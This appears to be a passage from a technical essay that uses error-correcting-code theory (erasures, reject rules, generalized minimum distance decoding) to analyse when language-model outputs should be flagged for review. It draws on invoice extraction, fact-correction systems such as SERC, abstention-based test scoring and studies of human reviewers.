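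The invoice software described in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) combines several partial verifiers. It first searches the original document for each extracted value. A value that doesn't appear there was probably invented. The software also checks whether the value is next to the right label, whether the line items add up to the subtotal, and whether the invoice date comes before the due date. None of these checks depends on the model's confidence.

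Values can pass such checks and still be wrong. *MADP* (2026) describes an invoice-processing system that raises the confidence of the fields involved to near certainty when the subtotal and the tax add up to the total. If the model swapped the subtotal and the tax, the sum would still be correct. The system also checks whether the tax rate is legal, which would catch most of these swaps, but two amounts in the same column could be swapped without affecting either check. Row totals, if the invoice has them, would reveal that mistake.

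### Reviewers who see only what is flagged

When a person or a stronger model redoes only the flagged items, an unflagged error is never repaired. The cost of the error is whatever harm it causes later, and the cost of a flag is one check. For this checker,

price ratio = cost of a missed error ÷ cost of a check

*MADP* describes a deployment in which a reviewer spends about 45 seconds on a flagged document, compared with about 120 seconds to process an invoice entirely by hand. At a labour cost of 40 euros an hour, a 45-second check costs 50 cents. If a wrong amount leads to a payment that takes 20 euros' worth of work to reverse, one missed error costs as much as 40 checks. If the amount only goes into a rough spending estimate, where a mistake does perhaps 25 cents' worth of damage, a missed error costs half as much as a check, and it is cheaper to leave errors alone. Neither ratio is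 related to the factor of two in the coding theorem.

When a checker uses row and column totals, the first three flags add almost no extra work, but a fourth can change a complete repair into none at all. A reviewer spends about the same time on each flag until the working day is full. A reviewer also doesn't need the other answers to be right. An unmarked error elsewhere in the invoice can cause a checker that uses totals to fill in a blank incorrectly, but a clerk who reads the missing amount from the page still gets the right number.

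Many real invoices fall between these cases. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that one extraction tool got 94 percent of all fields and 91 percent of line items right. At 91 percent accuracy, an invoice with 100 amounts would contain nine errors on average. Row and column totals are guaranteed to correct far fewer unmarked errors than that, although many of the sums would not match, showing that something was wrong. If all nine errors were flagged and the totals were legible, the checker could usually compute the correct amounts, and a clerk would have to look up only those in a closed loop.

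### Treating facts as symbols

If ordinary text had the redundancy of a code, a checker could use some statements to repair others. In *SERC*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) try to apply this idea to text written by language models, using *low-density parity-check codes* as their template. In these codes, each check covers only a few symbols, and each symbol normally appears in several checks. The decoder uses symbols that pass their checks to help work out the ones that fail.

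SERC treats a model's answer as a damaged codeword and the individual facts in it as symbols. It works in several steps:

1. The model writes an answer, and the system checks whether it is about the same person or thing as the results of a web search. If not, the model starts again with the search results in front of it.
2. The system splits each sentence into simple facts and writes one search query per sentence, which covers all of that sentence's facts.
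3. The model summarises what the search finds. The system then labels each fact as supported, contradicted or not found.
4. It corrects the contradicted facts and deletes those it could not find.
5. The model rewrites each sentence from the remaining facts, without seeing the original sentence.

In one example, the model described the rugby player Josh Mansour as a cricketer known for fast bowling. SERC corrected the sport and replaced the bowling with "strong ball-carrying skills". Without the first step, such corrections can go wrong. One biography first described the ornithologist Fernando da Costa Novaes as a footballer, and the corrected version called him an ornithologist and former attacking midfielder.

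Kim and colleagues tested the system on biographies using FActScore, which measures the share of facts that a reference source supports. They used two fairly small models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The comparison included Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), in which a model questions its own answer, tested both with and without search. It also included Re-Ex and RARR, which revise text using search results.

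| Method | Score, 8B model | Facts per answer | Score, 14B model | Facts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 0.60 | 23.9 | 0.49 | 21.2 |
| CoVe without search | 0.56 | 17.2 | 0.46 | 14.9 |
| CoVe with search | 0.73 | 17.7 | 0.74 | 17.5 |
| Re-Ex | 0.76 | 23.5 | 0.72 | 21.8 |
| RARR | 0.80 | 23.0 | 0.76 | 21.2 |
| SERC | 0.86 | 18.5 | 0.81 | 22.5 |

SERC has the highest score in both cases, but for the smaller model much of the gain comes from deletion. Multiplying the scores by the numbers of facts gives rough counts. The original answers contained about 14 supported facts and 10 unsupported ones. After correction with SERC, they contained about 16 supported and 3 unsupported. RARR left more of both, about 18 and 5. With the larger model, SERC replaced unsupported facts with supported ones, and the number of supported facts rose from about 10 to 18. On TruthfulQA, a set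 of questions that invite common misconceptions, SERC raised accuracy from 50 to 80 percent for the smaller model and from 67.5 to 85 percent for the larger one. Re-Ex came close, with 77.5 and 84.5 percent.

With the smaller model, SERC used about 39,500 tokens per biography, a third more than RARR. A version that checked every fact separately used about 72,600 and scored only 0.70. The size of SERC's improvement is somewhat uncertain because the smaller model's starting score ranges from 0.60 to 0.68 across the paper's comparisons, while SERC's final score is the same in all of them.

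SERC takes correct values from a search, so despite its name it doesn't decode the text as a parity-check decoder would. Each fact belongs to only one check, the query for its own sentence. Facts about a person do constrain one another a little. In the rugby example, a rugby player is unlikely to be famous for his bowling. Such constraints can raise suspicion about a statement, but they are rarely enough to correct it. For example, you can't work out someone's date of birth from their profession and birthplace. When the search finds nothing, SERC deletes the fact, which in coding terms leaves the erasure unfilled.

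The checks are also only partly independent of the model that wrote the text. The search results come from outside, but the same model summarises them and could misread them in favour of its own mistake. In a test on 20 biographies, Kim and colleagues switched off only the search. The smaller model's score fell from 0.683 to 0.670, and the larger one's from 0.543 to 0.537. With the search, the scores were 0.857 and 0.815. The improvement therefore came from the outside information, and the structure borrowed from coding theory brought none without it. *RAC*, which also splits answers into facts and corrects them against retrieved text, reports improvements of up to 30 percent without treating the text as a code.

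Park, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted LDPC Decoding via Syndrome-Verified Semantic Priors*, show how a language model can help a decoder when the message contains real redundancy. They simulated sending English text, protected by a low-density parity-check code, over a noisy channel. When the decoder got stuck, a language model guessed the intended letters from context. The decoder tested these guesses, discarded the ones that made too many parity checks fail, and ran again with the rest as hints. At one noise level this removed 73 percent of the wrong bits, compared with 21 percent when the ordinary decoder was given twice as many rounds.

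The sender had computed the parity bits before the language model received any input, so the model's confidence could not influence them. For every bit that a hint corrected directly, the decoder used the code's checks to correct about four others. In SERC, by contrast, confirming one fact seldom helps to recover another. But even a real parity check still passes when it covers two wrong bits, which is why the decoder had got stuck.

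It may be possible to create some redundancy by asking a model a second, related question. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) changes a programming problem into another whose correct solution has a known relationship to the original one. For example, one could ask for a program that encodes messages and another that decodes them, then check whether decoding an encoded message returns the original. The method assumes that wrong solutions change more than correct ones when the problem changes, so mistakes are less likely to match. Under that assumption, the paper proves that agreement between the two solutions is better evidence of correctness than being the most common answer to the original problem. If the model can't tell the two problems apart, the advantage disappears. If the solutions disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the mismatch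 alone doesn't show which, just as a failed ISBN check doesn't show which digit was mistyped.

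## When to flag and when to guess

The level of doubt at which an output is worth flagging depends on how much harder an unflagged error is for the checker to handle than a flag. With standard decoding, an error uses up two units of the code's minimum distance, an erasure uses one and a correct symbol uses none. If a guess is wrong with probability *q*, passing it on uses 2*q* units on average, while erasing it always uses 1. Erasing therefore uses less on average when the guess has more than a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

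Suppose an inner decoder narrows a symbol down to three values, with probabilities of 45, 30 and 25 percent. Its best guess is wrong 55 percent of the time and adds 1.1 to the load on average, so the decoder should erase the symbol. If the leading value had a probability of 60 percent, the guess would add only 0.8, and the decoder should keep it.

For a checker with price ratio *λ*, a guess costs *λq* times as much as a flag on average, so flagging is better when *q* is greater than 1/*λ*. In the invoice example, wrong payments have a ratio of 40, so every amount with more than a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong should be flagged. Rough estimates have a ratio of one half, which puts the threshold at 2. No probability can be that high, so guessing is always better for them.

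The ratio has to compare the time an error adds with the time a flag adds, both measured against a correct, unflagged output. This matters when the checker spends time on everything it receives. In the test-suite example, an error added 11 minutes and a flag added 10, so the ratio is 11/10 and the rule gives a break-even point of 10/11, the same as the direct calculation.

### Chow's reject rule

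The same rule appears in pattern recognition, where a machine that reads characters, for example, can reject an unclear one. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best way to choose what to reject. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error has a cost of 1 and a rejection has a cost of *c*. The classifier rejects an item when its most probable class has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. A guess has an expected cost of *q*, so this rule again picks the option with the lower expected cost. The rejection cost *c* equals 1/*λ*, and standard decoding corresponds to *c* = 1/2.

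Hellman and Raviv (1970) connected Chow's rule to coding in the same year, in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. They state the rule for two classes, note that the threshold depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection, and add that rejections are often called "erasures" in communication theory.

Applying the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold an item falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where the classifier answers if its confidence is above 80 percent. The decision is the same at 88 percent confidence as at 96 percent.

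If the probabilities are calibrated, they also limit how many items the rule can flag. Hellman and Raviv show that the share of flagged items, multiplied by the threshold for *q*, can't exceed the error rate the model would have if it answered every item, because each flagged item's chance of being wrong is at least the threshold. Suppose that error rate is 5 percent. With a price ratio of 2, the threshold is 1/2, so the model should flag at most 10 percent of items. With a ratio of 10, it should flag at most 50 percent. A model that flags 30 percent at a ratio of 2 must be underestimating its accuracy on many of the flagged items.

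Chow also found that the error rate at any threshold can be calculated from the share of items rejected at each threshold. Suppose that lowering the required confidence from 80 to 75 percent lets through 40 more answers. Each of these has a 20 to 25 percent chance of being wrong, so 8 to 10 of them should be errors. A builder can add up the expected errors from such steps to estimate how many errors each threshold lets through, without knowing which answers are right.

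All of this depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying satellite and other remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds for different kinds of question could also help with a language model that is overconfident on some of them. For example, answers with a stated confidence of 70 percent might be right 80 percent of the time for company names but only 45 percent of the time for dates. If a wrong guess is twice as bad for the checker as a flag, the model should guess the names and flag the dates, which requires separate thresholds because the stated confidence is the same for both.

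### Scoring a test so that guessing stops paying

The break-even rule for standard decoding is also the best strategy on a test that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −1 for a wrong one. A guess that is wrong with probability *q* earns (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q* points on average, which is positive only when *q* is below one half. Each item's score is 1 minus its contribution to the distance load, so the total score is the number of items minus the load. For the code with 255 symbols and minimum distance 33, standard decoding is guaranteed to succeed when the inner decoder's score is above 222.

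Other penalties give other thresholds. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above a target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

points. With a target of 75 percent, the penalty is 3. A model that is 80 percent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70 percent it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its formula gives 3.)

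The penalty turns out to be the price ratio minus one:

| Price ratio | Flag when the chance of being wrong exceeds | Confidence target | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% (never) | 0% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 33% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 3 |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| 40 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 39 |

The row with a ratio of 1 describes a test that counts only right answers, as most AI benchmarks do. A wrong guess doesn't lower the score on such a test, so abstaining never scores better than guessing.

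A scoring scale can also create this incentive by rewarding abstention. Kalai and colleagues (2026) give one point for a correct answer, *t* points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.75, a test-taker should answer only when more than 75 percent sure. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the scale with penalties, so the best strategy is the same.

The 2025 paper lists several exams that have used such penalties, namely India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics competitions and earlier versions of the American SAT. These exams state the scoring in the instructions, and Kalai and colleagues want AI tests to do the same. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains may score best at some penalties and a model that rarely abstains at others. If the test states the penalty, a single model can in principle score best at every penalty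 by adjusting how often it abstains.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 the SimpleQA questions along with the scoring rules. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below the zero they would have earned by declining every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right, but answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above three quarters.

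### Two possible answers or many

A calibrated model that chooses the more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time. With standard decoding, erasing its guess therefore leaves the average load unchanged when the two answers are equally likely and raises it otherwise.

This applies only when a missed error is at most twice as bad as a check. If a missed error is as bad as 40 checks, a yes-or-no answer with a 10 percent chance of being wrong is well worth flagging.

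When there are more than two possible answers, even the best guess can easily be more likely wrong than right. If *m* values are equally likely, a guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/*m* and adds an average of 2 − 2/*m* to the load. This average is 1 for two values, 1.5 for four and 1.99 for the 256 values of an 8-bit symbol. Erasing the 8-bit symbol instead of guessing cuts its average load by about half.

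Many factual questions are of this kind. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. A blind guess at a birthday is wrong about 364 times in 365, so it adds almost 2 to the load on average. Even crude flagging helps when most answers are wrong. For example, o4-mini got more than three quarters of the SimpleQA questions wrong and would have scored higher on the +1, 0, −1 scale by leaving the whole test blank.

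### Avoiding failure instead of lowering the average

Minimising the average penalty makes sense when penalties simply add up, as they do for a reviewer with time to spare. But a decoder may fail altogether once its load reaches *d*, so the goal there is to minimise the probability of reaching *d*. The choice with the lowest average penalty doesn't always do that.

Forney derived a better rule with the *Chernoff bound*, a standard limit on the probability that a sum of random quantities becomes large. For any number *x* greater than 1, *x*^load is at least *x*^*d* whenever the load reaches *d*. The probability of failure is therefore at most the average of *x*^load divided by *x*^*d*.

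If symbols are independent, the average of *x*^load is a product with one factor for each symbol. This makes it possible to decide about each symbol separately, by choosing the option with the smaller factor:

- An erased symbol always adds 1 to the load, so its factor is *x*.
- A symbol that is kept adds 0 with probability 1 − *q* and 2 with probability *q*, so its factor is (1 − *q*) + *qx*².

Erasing gives the smaller factor when

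*q* > 1 ÷ (1 + *x*)

Forney writes *x* as *e*^*s* and erases a symbol when the ratio of its wrong to its right probability, *q*/(1 − *q*), exceeds *e*^(−*s*), which is the same condition. The best *x* is the one that minimizes the bound, and it depends on how much redundancy the code has to spare. If *d* is barely above the average load, the best *x* is close to 1 and the threshold for *q* is close to one half, as in the break-even rule. As *d* increases, the best *x* rises and the threshold falls. A code with plenty of redundancy should therefore erase some guesses that are more likely right than wrong.

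### An example with 255 symbols

For example, a codeword might have 255 symbols, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being clear and 10 percent chance of being doubtful. The inner decoder's guess is wrong for 1 percent of the clear symbols and 40 percent of the doubtful ones. A doubtful symbol adds 0.8 to the load on average if the decoder keeps the guess and 1 if it erases the symbol, so under the break-even rule the decoder keeps the guess.

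The table gives the exact probability that the load reaches *d* under each policy. The code is a Reed–Solomon code, so increasing its distance leaves less room for data.

| Minimum distance | Data symbols | Failure if doubtful symbols are kept | Failure if they are erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 223 | 12.5% | 32.4% |
| 41 | 215 | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| 49 | 207 | 0.09% | 0.11% |
| 57 | 199 | 26 in a million | 11 in a million |
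| 65 | 191 | 0.44 in a million | 0.04 in a million |

When the code's distance is 33, erasing the doubtful symbols raises the failure rate from about one in eight to one in three. When the distance is 65, erasing symbols that are just as doubtful cuts the failure rate by a factor of about eleven.

Erasing the doubtful symbols raises the average load from 25.0 to 30.1 but lowers its standard deviation from 6.9 to 5.6. The load varies less because an erasure always adds 1, while a doubtful guess adds either 0 or 2. When the limit is 33, the higher average matters more because it uses up most of the remaining margin. When the limit is 65, only an unusually bad run of errors can cause a failure, and erasing makes such runs less likely.

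Forney's rule gives the right choice in both cases. At a distance of 33, the best *x* is about 1.16, so the decoder should erase a symbol only if it is more than 46 percent likely to be wrong. The doubtful symbols are 40 percent likely to be wrong, so the decoder should not erase them. At a distance of 65, the best *x* is about 2.11 and the threshold drops to 32 percent, so the decoder should erase them.

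The bound is a much better guide to which policy to choose than to the failure rate itself. At a distance of 65, the bound is 6.7 failures in a million without erasing and 0.43 in a million with it, both more than ten times the true rates. When the two policies are nearly equal, the bound can also lead to the wrong choice. At a distance of 49, it is slightly lower for erasing, but the true failure rate is still lower for keeping the guesses.

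The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true of a language model that misreads a whole column or repeats the same misconception. In the extreme case, the guesses for the doubtful symbols in a codeword are all wrong 40 percent of the time and all right otherwise. The average load is unchanged, and so is the failure rate with erasures, because the decoder ignores the doubtful values. But if the decoder keeps the guesses, it fails about 40 percent of the time at a distance of 33 and 7 percent at a distance of 65, so erasing is better at both distances. Mistakes that tend to occur together are a reason to flag more readily than the probability for each item suggests.

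### How much there is to gain

The probability of decoding failure approaches zero as a code grows longer only if the minimum distance per symbol is greater than the average load per symbol. As Forney points out, erasures reduce the distance needed only if some outputs are more likely wrong than right. Otherwise, they can make failures rarer, but they don't let the sender use less redundancy.

Erasing doubtful symbols can greatly reduce decoding failures. Suppose the guesses for those symbols in the example are wrong 90 percent of the time instead of 40. At a distance of 49, a decoder that keeps the guesses fails on about 55 percent of codewords, while one that erases the symbols fails on about one in 900.

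With the original 40 percent, erasing saves a modest amount of redundancy. A decoder that keeps every guess would need a distance of 71 to match the failure rate that erasing achieves at a distance of 65, so erasing saves six check symbols out of 70.

Forney made similar comparisons for a few simple channels with two possible inputs, where a guess is never more likely to be wrong than right. In one, the sender transmits a signal of +3 or −3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Forney calculated how quickly the failure probability falls as the code gets longer for a decoder without erasures, one with erasures and one that receives finer degrees of reliability. Erasures helped only slightly when the code had little redundancy. The improvement was greatest with a lot of redundancy, but even the decoder with finer degrees of reliability at most doubled the rate of decline. Erasures alone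 provided slightly more than half of the total improvement.

Forney concluded from these and later computations that erasures improve results substantially only when some outputs are more likely wrong than right, and moderately otherwise. A moderate improvement by this measure can still matter to a user, because doubling the rate of decline reduces a failure probability of about one in a thousand to about one in a million.

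Senger, Sidorenko and Zyablov (2009), in *On Generalized Minimum Distance Decoding Thresholds for the AWGN Channel*, worked out the best erasure threshold for a two-input channel with weak noise. The sender transmits +1 or −1, and the receiver erases any signal too close to zero. For a code with minimum distance *d*, about *d*/2 errors or *d* erasures can make decoding fail. If each symbol is wrong with probability *p* and erased with probability *r*, the probabilities of these failures are roughly *p*^(*d*/2) and *r*^*d*. Widening the band of erased signals makes errors rarer and erasures more common. The best width makes the two failure probabilities equal, which happens when *r* is the square root of *p*.

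If one symbol in 10,000 is an unmarked error, for example, then one in 100 should be an erasure. With this kind of noise, only about 12 percent of the erased symbols would have been guessed wrong. A reviewer who had to check each one would find most of the flags unnecessary, but they are worthwhile for a decoder with enough redundancy. In the limit of very weak noise, the gain from using erasures is about 1.4 decibels, so the sender can achieve the same failure rate with about 27 percent less energy.

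Comparing different ways of measuring doubt also requires a good threshold for each. In *Performance of Errors-and-Erasures Decoded Reed-Solomon Codes over Frequency-Selective Rayleigh Fading Channels*, Yang and Hanzo (2000) studied fading radio links where each symbol can take many values. Decoding with erasures again did better than decoding without them. Of the two reliability scores they tried for choosing the erasures, one worked better, provided each had its own best threshold.

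## What to send with a flag: the unit, the best guess and the degree of doubt

A flag can cover a single fact or a whole answer. It can come with the doubtful answer or replace it, and it can be a plain mark or a score. Engineers designing error-correcting codes had to make the same choices about what an inner decoder passes to the outer decoder.

### How much a flag should cover

In the two-stage scheme that Lin and Kasami studied for NASA, the inner decoder handles segments that each contain several symbols of the outer code. Sometimes it detects errors in a segment but can't correct them or locate the wrong symbols. It can then either erase all *m* symbols in the segment, which uses *m* units of the outer code's minimum distance, or keep the symbols and mark the segment, which uses two units for each wrong symbol and none for the correct ones.

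Erasing a segment therefore uses less distance when more than half of its symbols are wrong. The inner decoder can't count the wrong symbols, so the rule relies on probabilities. The decoder leaves the segment alone if it is much less likely to have more than half its symbols wrong than half or fewer, and erases it otherwise. The mark on a segment left alone still matters, because the outer decoder rejects the whole block if too many segments are marked.

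Suppose a language model gives an answer with ten claims, two of them false. If each claim counts as a symbol, the distance load depends on what the model flags:

| Flagged | Erasures | Errors left | Distance load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The whole answer | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both false claims | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One false claim and one true one | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Both false claims and two true ones | 4 | 0 | 4 |

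Flagging the whole answer is worse here than flagging nothing. It would reduce the load from 18 to 10 if the model had confused two people with the same name and got nine claims wrong. Flagging individual claims reduces the load if more than half of the flagged claims are false.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) calls a single uncertainty score for a long answer "both impractical and undesirable", because it can't show which claims are correct. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, measured how much the choice of unit matters. They gave GPT-5.4 the 2,280 prompts of LongFact, which ask for long factual answers, and split the answers into 11,705 claims. The evidence supported 92.3 percent of the claims. The table compares releasing everything with withholding doubtful answers or doubtful claims. The counts were calculated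 from the published percentages, and each withheld claim counts as an erasure in the load.

| Policy | Claims withheld | Unsupported claims among them | Unsupported claims released | Distance load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 0 | 901 | 1,802 |
| Withhold whole answers | 4,340 | 772 | 129 | 4,598 |
| Withhold single claims | 882 | 768 | 133 | 1,148 |

Withholding whole answers and withholding single claims caught nearly the same number of unsupported claims. But withholding whole answers also removed about 3,570 supported claims, compared with 114 for single claims. For a checker with a price ratio of 2, flagging whole answers would be much worse than not flagging, while flagging single claims would cut the load by more than a third.

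About 87 percent of the withheld single claims were unsupported. Huang and colleagues had fitted their scoring system to other answers from the same benchmark, so that share might be lower on unfamiliar kinds of question.

A large unit does less harm if its parts belong to different checks. Lin and Kasami arrange this by *interleaving*, which puts each symbol of a segment into a different outer codeword. For example, five codewords of the code with 255 symbols and distance 33 can be sent in 255 segments of five symbols each. Without interleaving, each codeword fills 51 segments and can be recovered only if no more than six of them are lost. With interleaving, each codeword has one symbol in every segment, so all five can be recovered after the loss of any 32 segments. If each segment independently has a 5 percent chance of erasure and no other faults occur, the chance that at least one codeword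 can't be recovered is about 6 percent without interleaving and less than one in a million with it.

The invoice with row and column totals is arranged similarly. If one shop's column is blurred and the model flags all ten amounts in it, each product row loses only one amount, which the row total can restore.

Some doubts concern only part of a claim. If the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but doesn't confirm the year, Huang and colleagues' system can drop the year and keep the city. Their figures imply that dropping such details restored about 260 of the withheld claims in a vaguer form, and that about 245 of these were supported.

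Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, have the model write several increasingly vague versions of each doubtful claim. It then keeps the most specific version whose confidence passes a threshold, so "born in London" might become "born in England". To measure how much information remains, they estimate how many people fit each description. On a scale where a claim true of everyone scores 0, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28.

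They compared this method with deleting doubtful claims, using the average error rate across different amounts of retained information. For biographies, this method's error rate was 21 percent lower on average across five models, and 36 percent lower with GPT-5.2. But unless the system also flags the claims it has made vaguer, a checker can't see that a detail is missing and won't look for it.

Readers' doubts aren't always about single claims. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight anything uncertain in long answers from a language model. The participants highlighted words, sentences, whole passages and relationships between statements. One noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. A system that scores claims one at a time could miss this, because each date may look plausible by itself.

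### Sending the best guess

Forney's inner decoder sends its best guess even for a symbol it labels unreliable. The outer decoder can ignore the guess, so sending it is never worse than sending a blank. The same is true for any checker that can ignore a flagged value completely.

The guess can also rescue a repair that would be impossible with blanks. Suppose the model flags the bread and milk amounts for shops 3 and 7. After subtracting the legible amounts from the totals, the checker knows the following sums:

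| | Shop 3 | Shop 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | ? | ? | 50 |
| Milk | ? | ? | 90 |
| Sum | 60 | 80 | |

The four blanks form a closed loop, so the sums don't determine them. The bread for shop 3 could be anything from 0 to 50, and each choice fixes the other three amounts. Suppose the model also sent its guesses of 20 and 30 for bread and 40 and 80 for milk. If the bread for shop 3 is 20, the other amounts must be 30, 40 and 50, which agrees with three of the guesses. Every other solution agrees with at most one. The checker can conclude that the 80 should be 50 if no more than one guess is wrong.

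People may be unable to ignore a value once they have seen it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) reports experiments in which better-informed participants could not ignore their private information even when it would have paid to do so. Trading in a market reduced the effect by about half.

The same problem can affect someone who reviews an AI system's flagged answers. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports that people performed significantly better when they were told that the system had deferred a case to them but were not shown its prediction.

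A simple model shows when a guess does harm. Suppose a reviewer who works alone is right 90 percent of the time. When shown a guess, the reviewer adopts it without checking in one case out of five, regardless of whether it is right. The effect on accuracy is then

change in accuracy = share adopted unchecked × (accuracy of the guess − accuracy of the reviewer)

Showing the reviewer the flagged guesses lowers the reviewer's accuracy from 90 to 80 percent if 40 percent of the guesses are right, but raises it from 90 to 91 percent if 95 percent are right.

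Whether to show the guess therefore depends partly on the threshold for flagging. If confidence is calibrated and an error is twice as bad as a flag, flagged guesses are more likely wrong than right, so a reviewer is usually better off without them. If an error is 40 times as bad, the system flags any guess with more than a 1 in 40 chance of being wrong, so most flagged guesses may be right. A system can also hide the guess until the reviewer has entered an answer, then ask for a second look if the two differ, so that the guess doesn't influence the reviewer's first attempt.

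A guess with a warning is not an erasure, because people can still accept the guess. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging all the wrong statements and no others reduced the share of wrong statements that people accepted from 59 to 34 percent.

Withholding the AI's answer can also influence people. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained missed significantly more findings, possibly because they took the abstention as a sign that there was nothing to find. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proposes a system that learns which information to show in each case and always leaves the decision to the person.

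### Sending the degree of doubt

A plain flag treats a guess with a 51 percent chance of being wrong in the same way as one that is almost certainly wrong. Forney's *generalized minimum distance decoding* lets the inner decoder give each symbol a reliability between 0 and 1 instead. A symbol with reliability *α* adds

- 1 − *α* to the load if it is correct
- 1 + *α* if it is wrong

With a reliability of 0, both amounts are 1, as for an erasure. With a reliability of 1, they are 0 and 2, as for an unflagged symbol. At most one codeword can have a weighted load below *d*. To find it, the outer decoder repeatedly uses a standard decoder that accepts only erasures and unmarked symbols:

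1. It ranks the symbols by reliability.
2. It erases none of them if *d* is odd, or the least reliable one if *d* is even.
3. It runs the standard decoder on the result.
4. If this produces a codeword, it calculates the weighted load on the assumption that this codeword was sent. If the load is below *d*, it accepts the codeword and stops.
5. Otherwise it erases the next two least reliable symbols and tries again, until it has tried *d* − 1 erasures.

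The decoder adds two erasures at a time because the standard decoder needs two units of distance to correct each error, so a single extra unit would go unused. The procedure takes at most (*d* + 1)/2 trials, which is 17 for a code with distance 33.

The earlier example with two straight lines, in which *d* is 4 and two heights change, shows how the trials work. Each height now has a reliability:

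| *x* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Received | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Reliability | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Without the reliabilities, the receiver can't choose between the correct line, *y* = 2*x* + 1, and *y* = 3*x* + 1. In the first trial, the decoder erases the height 5, which is correct. Three of the remaining four points lie on *y* = 3*x* + 1, so the standard decoder returns the wrong line. That line misses the 3, which has a reliability of 1, and the 5. Its weighted load is 4.5, which is above 4, so the decoder rejects it. In the second trial, the decoder erases 5, 10 and 13, and the remaining two points give *y* = 2*x* + 1. The weighted load is 3.5, so the decoder accepts the right line.

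Rudra and Kundu (2007), in *Generalized Minimum Distance Decoding*, use a random cutoff that helps explain why one of the trials must succeed whenever the weighted load of the correct codeword is below *d*. Suppose the decoder picks a random number between 0 and 1 and erases every symbol whose reliability is lower. It will erase a symbol with reliability 0.3 in 70 percent of cases. On average, that symbol adds 0.7 to the ordinary load if it is correct and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 if it is wrong. It adds the same amounts to the weighted load, so the weighted load is the average of the ordinary loads over all possible cutoffs. If that average is below *d*, the ordinary load must be below *d* for at least one cutoff.

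### What the extra information gains

Degrees of doubt are useful because the smallest number of errors that can mislead an inner decoder also leaves detectable signs in the block. Suppose the inner code has distance 8 and the outer code has distance 33, so the product of the distances is 264. Four flipped bits can leave a block halfway between two inner codewords and cause a wrong guess. Seventeen wrong guesses can defeat the outer code, so a decoder that doesn't use degrees of doubt may fail after 17 × 4 = 68 flipped bits, about a quarter of the product.

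The inner decoder can instead set each block's reliability by how many bits it had to change to reach a valid codeword. It gives 1 for no changes, 0.75 for one, 0.5 for two, 0.25 for three and 0 for four or more. A block halfway between two codewords then counts as an erasure. Noise must flip all eight bits that separate two codewords to produce a wrong block with a reliability of 1. Each block adds at most a quarter of its number of flipped bits to the weighted load, so the load stays below 33 and decoding succeeds as long as fewer than 132 bits are flipped. That limit is half of the product and twice the limit without reliabilities.

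Much of this gain is possible with only a few attempts at decoding. *Reduced GMD Decoding* (Weber and Abdel-Ghaffar, 2003) studies decoders that make fewer attempts or use fewer levels of reliability. Its results imply that, for codes with large distances, one attempt with the best fixed number of erasures raises the limit from a quarter to a third of the product, and two attempts raise it to two fifths.

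On a channel with two possible inputs and very weak noise, a decoder without reliabilities needs twice as much signal energy as the best possible decoder, and one with plain erasures needs about 46 percent more than the best. With three levels of reliability and two decoding attempts, a decoder needs less than 26 percent more for codes with large distances.

More levels can also make a restricted decoder worse. If it makes only one attempt and always erases the same number of symbols, adding a "completely unreliable" level raises the energy it needs from 2 to 2.2 times the minimum. Every correct symbol at that level adds 1 to the load of the right codeword, and a single attempt can't compensate for this.

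Forney's analysis also gives the best reliability for each symbol. If a guess is wrong with probability *q*, it is

*α* = ln[(1 − *q*)/*q*] ÷ (2 ln *x*)

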